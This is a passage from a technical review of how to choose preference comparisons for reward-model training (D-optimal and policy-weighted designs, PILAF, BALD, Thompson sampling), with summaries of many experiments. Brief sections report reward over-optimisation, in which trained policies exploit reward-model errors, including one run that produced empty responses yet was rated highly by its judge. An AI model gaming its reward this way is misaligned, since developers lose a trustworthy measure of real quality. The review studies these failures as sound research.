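The D-optimal design needs 67% more labels than the best design for this policy. With $d$ such weights, it could need up to $d$ times as many if the policy is sensitive to only one of them. But if the developer is wrong about the sensitivities, the design tailored to them needs more than five times as many labels as the D-optimal one.

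Han and colleagues' theorem doesn't need fixed features, because it covers scores that are smooth but non-linear in the parameters. It assumes that some parameter value reproduces the ideal policy exactly and that the labelled pairs cover every direction the comparisons could reveal. It also assumes that the expected training loss has a single global minimum and that training finds the minimum of the loss on the actual labels. The single-minimum assumption fails for a network whose hidden units can swap places, because such a network has many equivalent minima. A developer has to calculate $I$ and $\Sigma$ from the starting model, so the earlier caveat about training that moves the model far still applies.

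### Does the policy criterion beat D-optimality?

Han and colleagues made one direct comparison with a D-optimal method, in a simulation with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. At every budget, their design had a smaller average shortfall than Dope, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, by 4% to 44%. Its shortfall was 58% to 61% smaller than that of ActiveDPO when ActiveDPO was restricted to a single batch. In related simulations, a design calculated from the starting parameters did almost as well as one calculated from the true parameters. In all of these tests, the assumed model is correct by construction.

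They also trained real language models, using last-layer features to calculate the design. For film reviews, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier as the simulated annotator. In one test, they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In another, they chose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both, their design gave higher rewards for the same divergence from the starting model.

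For dialogue, they trained Pythia-2.8B on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's training data. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers to 500 test prompts with the preferred answers in the dataset. The model trained on the selected comparisons won more often at both training set sizes and all three sampling temperatures.

The baseline in these tests used the first comparisons in the pool, or the first two responses to each prompt. For the film reviews, this is close to choosing at random, because the model generated the responses independently. The dialogue data comes from separate helpfulness and harmlessness collections, so the first half of the file may not be representative. Neither test includes a D-optimal design, so they don't show whether targeting the policy improves on targeting the weights.

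### Changing the responses instead of the pairs

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, intervene one step earlier, when the language model generates the responses. Half the time, their method samples both responses from the current model in the usual way. The rest of the time, it samples one from a version pushed further away from the starting model and the other from a version pulled back towards it. If $h$ and $h_0$ are the current and starting models' scores for the next token, the two versions use

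$$(1+\beta)h - \beta h_0 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\beta)h + \beta h_0.$$

The annotator therefore compares a response that follows the model's recent changes with one that partly undoes them. Generating a pair takes about 50% more computation, but the number of labels is the same.

Feng and colleagues prove that, in a slightly idealised version of PILAF, the labels are most informative about the directions in which the objective is most sensitive. If the model can also represent the true reward exactly, the shortfall is of order $d/n$ for $d$ parameters, whatever the true reward. In the two-weight example, the bottom row of the table matches the labels to the sensitivities, and it has the same trace as equal shares. So this matching is not necessarily the best way to divide a budget, but PILAF does it without calculating or inverting a matrix.

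They tested it by training Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's dialogue prompts. A public reward model simulated the annotator and also scored the results. The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, so higher is better.

| How the two responses are sampled | Reward, large batches | KL divergence, large batches | Objective, large batches | Objective, new labels at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
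| both from the current model | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| best and worst of eight, by the model's own reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| one from the current model, one from the starting model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

With large batches, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training and labelling. It has no benefit in the first round, when the current and starting models are the same, and all these runs began from a model that had already completed a round. Han and colleagues' design is for that first round. The two methods could be combined, but Feng and colleagues did not test PILAF with any rule for choosing among the generated pairs.

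### Errors at the top of the ranking

Optimisation changes which responses the language model produces, so it also changes which errors matter. Lambert's textbook describes the usual symptom, reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality of the responses eventually falls.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace this to mistakes about the best responses. In their analysis, a response's true reward is its percentile among the starting model's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model uses the same scale but may put responses in the wrong order. If $t(u)$ is the true reward of a response that it scores at $u$, the trained policy's average true reward is

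$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

The exponential comes from the formula for the best policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the total weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

Two reward models can rank random pairs equally accurately but produce policies of very different quality. For example, one model might reverse the order of the worse half of the responses and another the better half, with both otherwise perfect. Each is wrong only about pairs within the reversed half, so both rank 75% of random pairs correctly. A policy trained on the first produces responses that average 0.898, compared with 0.900 for a perfect reward model. A policy trained on the second averages 0.595, compared with 0.5 for the starting model.

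Zhang and colleagues find that ranking just the top 10% of responses correctly is enough to bring the policy close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. They simplify the analysis by assuming that the reward model's mistakes depend only on a response's true quality. Real reward models also make mistakes based on length or style, which can affect good and bad responses alike.

A D-optimal design treats a pair of poor responses the same as a pair of excellent ones if their feature differences are equal. A developer can correct for this by putting more good responses in the candidate pool. The starting model rarely produces such responses. A stronger model can supply them, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on its answers may learn their superficial features rather than what makes them good. They used the stronger model's answers to write grading rubrics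 instead. Refining a rubric with one pair of great responses gave a trained model a 36.8% win rate on general prompts, compared with 33.5% for a pair of good ones.

### When the determinant is still a sensible default

For a linear score, $I$ is the covariance of the features of the responses that the policy produces. This equals half the average of $zz^\top$ over pairs of responses drawn independently from the policy. Up to a constant, Han and colleagues' trace is therefore

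$$\mathrm{tr}(I\,M^{-1}) = \tfrac12\, E\big[z^\top M^{-1} z\big],$$

or half the average prediction variance over pairs that the policy might produce. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, an unweighted D-optimal design keeps every variance in the pool at or below $d$, the lowest possible cap, so the trace is at most $d/2$ for any policy whose responses all come from the pool. This is a good reason to use the D-optimal design when the developer doesn't know what the trained policy will be like.

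Over-optimisation is a further reason to prefer a D-optimal design to one tailored to the current policy. A tailored design gives few labels to directions in which the current policy's responses hardly vary, but training may push the policy in those directions if the reward model wrongly assigns them high reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which optimising a reward that looks predictive on the training data lowers the true acceptance rate. This can happen when a spurious feature, such as length, is correlated with quality in the training data but not in the responses the policy learns to produce. If the pool contains a few pairs that break this correlation, their prediction variance is high, so a D-optimal design tends to select them, but it can't help if the pool contains none.

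Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that the default works in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They derived a policy-weighted trace, much like that of Han and colleagues, for labels from AI judges whose preferences differ from people's. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges, 15 combinations of budgets and 15 random splits. Regret here measures how far the resulting policy is from one based on a separate set of human votes.

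| Choice of comparisons | Policy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| no new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| policy-weighted, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| policy-weighted, allowing for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

D-optimal selection had half the regret of random labelling, although the two were equally accurate. It also did slightly better than the policy-weighted design that ignored the judges' bias. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes did worse than collecting no new labels. But the reward model had only two features, so the test is only weak evidence about reward models with thousands.

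The full method of Du and colleagues did best, but it needs earlier data to learn how the judges are biased. In a simulation with 960 labels from the judge and 960 from people, it did worse than the simpler policy-weighted design when there was little earlier data. The two did about equally well with 960 earlier observations, and the full method did better with 1,920.

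## Has active selection beaten random labelling in practice?

Active selection has beaten random labelling in many experiments, but the largest reductions in labels come from tests with simulated annotators, one of which needed only a tenth as many. With human annotators, the results range from no gain to needing about two-thirds fewer labels. Most of the largest experiments tested rules other than D-optimal design, though these rules use some of the same quantities.

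### How close are the other rules to D-optimal design?

Let $p$ be the predicted chance that one response beats the other, and $v$ the variance of the predicted reward gap. The greedy D-optimal rule picks the pair with the largest $p(1-p)v$. A neural network has no exact formula for $v$, so many researchers train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting weights and measure how much the models disagree. One rule picks the pair on which the models' predicted win probabilities vary most. Another, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), picks the pair whose label it estimates would most reduce uncertainty about the parameters.

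The table gives scores for an evenly matched pair with $v = 0.1$ and a lopsided pair with $p = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$. The formulas for BALD and ensemble variance are approximations for small $v$.

| Rule | Score | Even pair | Lopsided pair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy D-optimal | $p(1-p)v$ | 0.025 | 0.045 | lopsided |
| BALD | $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)v$ | 0.013 | 0.023 | lopsided |
| ensemble variance | $[p(1-p)]^2 v$ | 0.006 | 0.004 | even |
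| closest to a tie | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | even |

BALD is almost the same rule as greedy D-optimal selection when choosing a single pair. They differ when choosing a batch, because BALD in its usual form scores each pair only once, as the practical version of APO does, and can fill the batch with near-duplicates.

### Two tests on the same human labels

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran what they believed was the first test of active selection with human labels and fine-tuned language models. Earlier researchers had found that a similar method helped in about three-quarters of robotics and Atari tasks. Gleave and Irving used 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People had already labelled each pair, but the algorithm received a label only after selecting that pair.

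Gleave and Irving used a reward model with 417 million parameters. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained network with a new random final layer, and training adjusted all its layers. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 pairs at random and kept one. They tried three rules for choosing it: the pair closest to a tie, the pair with the largest ensemble variance, and Thompson sampling, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen ensemble member. After 4,096 labels and five runs with different random seeds, none of the rules had produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random labelling.

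One of Gleave and Irving's two explanations is that the ensemble members may be too alike, because they all start from one pretrained model. To check, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as a simulated annotator, so that they knew each prediction's true error. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error.

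They also point out that label noise varies greatly between pairs. Some pairs are close because people disagree about them, and another label on such a pair may teach the model very little. This explains why choosing near-ties failed. But the ensemble variance was meant to separate disagreement among people from uncertainty in the model, so its failure is probably due to the poor uncertainty estimates.

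Selection also had little room to improve accuracy in this experiment. Each pair was chosen from 16 random ones, so selection could make a rare kind of pair at most 16 times as common as in the pool. Even when trained on all 92,858 labels, the same network agreed with annotators only 62% of the time, so a perfect choice of 4,096 labels might not have raised accuracy much.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) trained an ensemble of small networks on the frozen last-layer features of a seven-billion-parameter language model. BALD again did no better than random labelling on the Reddit data. The pool contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and BALD often picked several pairs with the same prompt for one batch.

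The paper's own rule, BAL-PM, adds a bonus to the BALD score for prompts with few labelled prompts nearby in feature space, and updates the bonus after each choice within a batch. BAL-PM matched random labelling with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit test set and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which the training pool did not include. The saving on Reddit was almost the same with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, and BALD still gave no benefit at those sizes.

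The label savings look larger than the improvement in predictions. On the Reddit test set, the average loss in the main comparison ranged from roughly 0.63 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Because the loss falls so slowly as labels are added, a slightly better model can correspond to thousands fewer labels. Melo and colleagues also did not train a language model with the resulting rewards.

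BAL-PM's success shows that varied batches can matter, but the determinant measures a different kind of variety, in the feature differences between responses. A D-optimal batch may therefore contain several pairs from one prompt if their differences point in different directions. The experiment does not show whether a D-optimal rule would have avoided BALD's failure. Repetition also does not fully explain Gleave and Irving's result, because they took each pair from a new random draw of 16.

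### A tenfold saving with a simulated annotator

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger gain. For each prompt, the language model Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and the selection rule chose two to compare. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that took frozen Gemini Nano features as input. A second reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro, simulated the annotator by sampling each label from the Bradley-Terry model.

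The best method, double Thompson sampling, draws two members of the ensemble at random and compares the responses they score highest. If both score the same response highest, it draws again. With about a tenth as many labels, it matched the score that random pairs reached with 30,000. The score was how often the simulator preferred the trained reward model's top-rated response out of 100 to an ordinary Gemini Nano response, averaged over five seeds.

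Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested infomax, which chooses the pair with the largest ensemble variance in win probability. It did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggest that infomax keeps collecting information about responses it could already rule out. Zhao and Jun saw D-optimal selection improve early and then stall in a similar way.

Double Thompson sampling suits this test because only the top of the ranking affects the score. Random pairs mostly contain ordinary responses, so labelling them gives little information about which of 100 responses is best. The training procedure may also have affected the size of the gain, because it kept only the latest 3,200 labels in memory. A reward model retrained on all 30,000 random labels might have been a stronger baseline.

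### When larger gaps make better training data

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested whether the selected labels were useful to a new model. They collected responses from 30 open-weight language models to the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. An ensemble on frozen features chose one pair of responses per prompt, and a language model judged the pair. They then trained a separate reward model and a DPO model on each resulting dataset, both starting from the same eight-billion-parameter language model.

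The table gives the improvement over that starting model. The paper treats differences of at least 0.02 for the reward model and 0.008 for the DPO model as significant.

| Selection rule | Reward model's gain | DPO model's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| infomax | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.312 | 0.127 |
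| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Infomax, the closest of these rules to D-optimal design, was not significantly better than random selection for the reward model and was clearly worse for DPO. Double Thompson sampling was worse than random on both measures. It tended to compare two strong responses, which gave the new models little contrast to learn from.

The two successful rules are designed to select pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the response that one ensemble member scores highest with the response that another scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons beat models trained on 60,000 random ones.

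Very lopsided pairs provide little information about the weights, so these rules probably did not succeed by estimating the weights more precisely. A label also gives the language model an example to imitate and one to avoid, and the determinant does not measure how useful those examples are. About two-thirds of DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection for DPO came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general response quality. The advantage was only 1.6 percentage points on mathematics, and there was none on instruction following.

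### Random labelling holds up in online DPO

In online DPO, the language model generates new responses as it trains, and a judge compares them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in this setting with four models of up to seven billion parameters. The judges included three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. The selection rule first kept the prompts on which the model's responses had high entropy, meaning that the model gave its own responses low probability on average. It then chose the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO. This was the only active rule the paper tested, and it was not D-optimal.

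The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model. Random labelling had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With GPT-5 itself, random labelling won 54.7% of comparisons and active selection won 49.0%. These results show no consistent benefit from active selection, but with only three seeds per average, they don't establish a general advantage for random labelling. One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice.

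Active selection seemed to prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under random labelling but stayed level under active selection. The standard deviation under random labelling was 15.9 points, about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce. With another judge, the average fall was 12.4 points under random labelling and 0.4 under active selection.

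Active selection did not provide this protection in every setting. On UltraFeedback, active selection with one of the judges lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 9.4 points on average, while random labelling raised it by 1.1. Oh and colleagues describe the method as a possible way to reduce variance in fragile models, but don't recommend it by default.

Their rule and DeltaUCB both favour large gaps, but only one succeeded, possibly because the candidate responses differed. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality. Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single model and used that model's own implied reward to find the gaps. Those responses may not have differed enough in quality for the rule to select a large gap.

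### Does better uncertainty lead to better selection?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty but does not test whether any of them chooses better labels. One is close to the last-layer formula in D-optimal design. It calculates each reward's standard deviation from its features and the inverse information matrix, but omits the factor $p(1-p)$ to save computation. The others are an ensemble of small networks on frozen features, an ensemble that adapts all the layers, and a method that repeatedly switches off random units in a DPO model.

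The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the training sets from about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The evaluation score rises for confident correct rankings and falls for confident wrong ones. The last-layer formula scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks scored higher than it when the training set was UltraFeedback.

The starting model mattered more. Both methods with frozen features did much better when those features came from a model trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. With features from a general language model, they did worse than the two methods that trained more of the network. A developer using a last-layer design therefore has good reason to start from an existing reward model.

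These scores are only indirect evidence about choosing pairs. *RewardUQ* counts a ranking as confident if the uncertainty intervals of the two rewards don't overlap. D-optimal design uses the variance of the difference between the two rewards, which can be small even when both rewards are uncertain, because features shared by the two responses cancel out.

Even accurate uncertainty estimates may not make active selection worthwhile. In simulated robot and maze tasks, Zhou and Biyik tested several methods with both actively and randomly chosen comparisons. Active selection clearly helped an ensemble and two other Bayesian approximations, but it did not help their own method, even though that method predicted preferences about as well as the best alternative.

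### The experiments side by side

The table lists the main experiments on choosing preference comparisons. Those down to Du and colleagues include a D-optimal rule, either as the method being tested or as a baseline. The remaining experiments test only related methods.

| Study | Labels | Features | Selection rule | Baseline | Budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | simulated, linear reward | fixed | D-optimal | next best method | 150 rankings; 300 comparisons | same result as 500 and 1,000 |
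| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | simulated, linear reward | fixed | greedy D-optimal | versions without it | set by the algorithm | far fewer labels |
| Liu and colleagues (DualAL) | human | frozen | D-optimal for pairs and annotators | random | 5,000 | slightly better; choosing only pairs did worse than random |
| Shen and colleagues | simulated | frozen, with a small trained network | D-optimal | six other rules | 125–1,000 per round | best overall |
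| Kveton and colleagues | AI rankings | trained; last layer used for selection | greedy D-optimal | four other methods | about 4,000 | among the top three at larger budgets |
| Lin and colleagues (ActiveDPO) | simulated | trained; gradients used for selection | greedy D-optimal, unweighted | random, APO, APLP | 50 per round | usually higher reward |
| Zhao and Jun | human | frozen | unsettled rankings | D-optimal and others | batches of 50 | new rule ahead; D-optimal stalled |
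| Han and colleagues, simulation | simulated | fixed | policy-weighted | D-optimal | several | 4–44% smaller shortfall than D-optimal |
| Du and colleagues | AI judges, scored on human votes | two fixed features | D-optimal and policy-weighted | random | 15 combinations | D-optimal halved regret; equal accuracy |
| Das and colleagues (APO) | simulated | GPT-2 | widest uncertainty | random | 250 | better than random with 2,000 |
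| Han and colleagues, dialogue | human | trained; last layer used for selection | policy-weighted | first pairs in the file | 80,400 or 96,480 | more wins |
| Gleave and Irving | human | trained | near-ties, ensemble variance, Thompson | random | 4,096 | no significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | human | frozen | BALD plus prompt variety | random | up to 24,000 | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | simulated | frozen | double Thompson | random | about 3,000 | same result as 30,000 |
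| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge | frozen for selection, then trained | large plausible gaps | random | 5,000–10,000 | better DPO model than with 60,000 |
| Oh and colleagues | AI judges | trained | entropy and reward gap | random | 625 training steps | no consistent gain |
| Zhou and Biyik | simulated | small trained networks | expected information gain | random | 60 | helped some methods |

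D-optimal design has succeeded most clearly in experiments with simulated labels and fixed or nearly fixed features. The results are weaker with human labels. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from choosing pairs alone, and Zhao and Jun found that the benefit faded. No experiment in the table combines human labels, a fully trained network and a D-optimal rule, although many developers would want to use the method in that setting.

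Frozen features seem to help, but they don't guarantee success, since BALD failed with them on the Reddit summaries. ActiveDPO succeeded while training the whole network. Successful methods more often had a varied pool to choose from and a selection rule suited to the final test. Methods that selected comparisons only for being near-ties have mostly done poorly. The experiments differ in many ways at once, so these patterns can't establish which difference caused a given result.

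### What a Bradley-Terry annotator hides

A simulated annotator that follows the Bradley-Terry model produces exactly the kind of label noise that the reward model assumes. Dwaracherla and colleagues made their simulator more complex than the model learning from it, so the learner could not necessarily reproduce the true reward, but the labels still had independent logistic noise. The simulator repeated its answer on the same pair about 62% of the time, as it would if the better response always had a 74% chance of winning. Its favoured response matched the human choice on about 75% of Anthropic's held-out comparisons.

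Annotators also make other kinds of mistakes. Suppose they click at random on 10% of comparisons and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the gap that a Bradley-Terry fit would produce from unlimited labels on one pair.

| True reward gap | Better response wins, no random clicks | Better response wins, 10% random clicks | Fitted gap | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 | 11% |
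| 2.4 | 91.7% | 87.5% | 1.95 | 19% |
| 6.0 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.90 | 52% |

With one feature, the D-optimal design uses pairs with a gap of 2.4. It would underestimate the weight by 19%, while a less informative design that used only pairs with a gap of 1 would underestimate it by 11%. With a Bradley-Terry simulator, both designs would converge to the correct weight, and the D-optimal one would need fewer labels, so the simulation would not reveal its extra bias.

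Real annotators can also share a bias. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and trained a model that simply copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought that annotators under time pressure had preferred copied sentences because they were easy to check for accuracy. Choosing comparisons more efficiently could have taught the model the same bias with fewer labels.

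Using one simulator for both training and testing can hide even complete failure. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B gave empty responses to all 16 sample prompts after training, yet the Beaver judge rated its output above the starting model's more than 70% of the time.

Researchers can avoid simulated labels without paying for new human ones by hiding the labels in an existing human dataset and revealing each one only when the algorithm selects that pair. Gleave and Irving did this, as did Melo and colleagues. The algorithm can then choose only pairs that someone has already judged, so Gleave and Irving warn that the method may underestimate the benefit of active selection, because newly written pairs could be more informative than any in the dataset.
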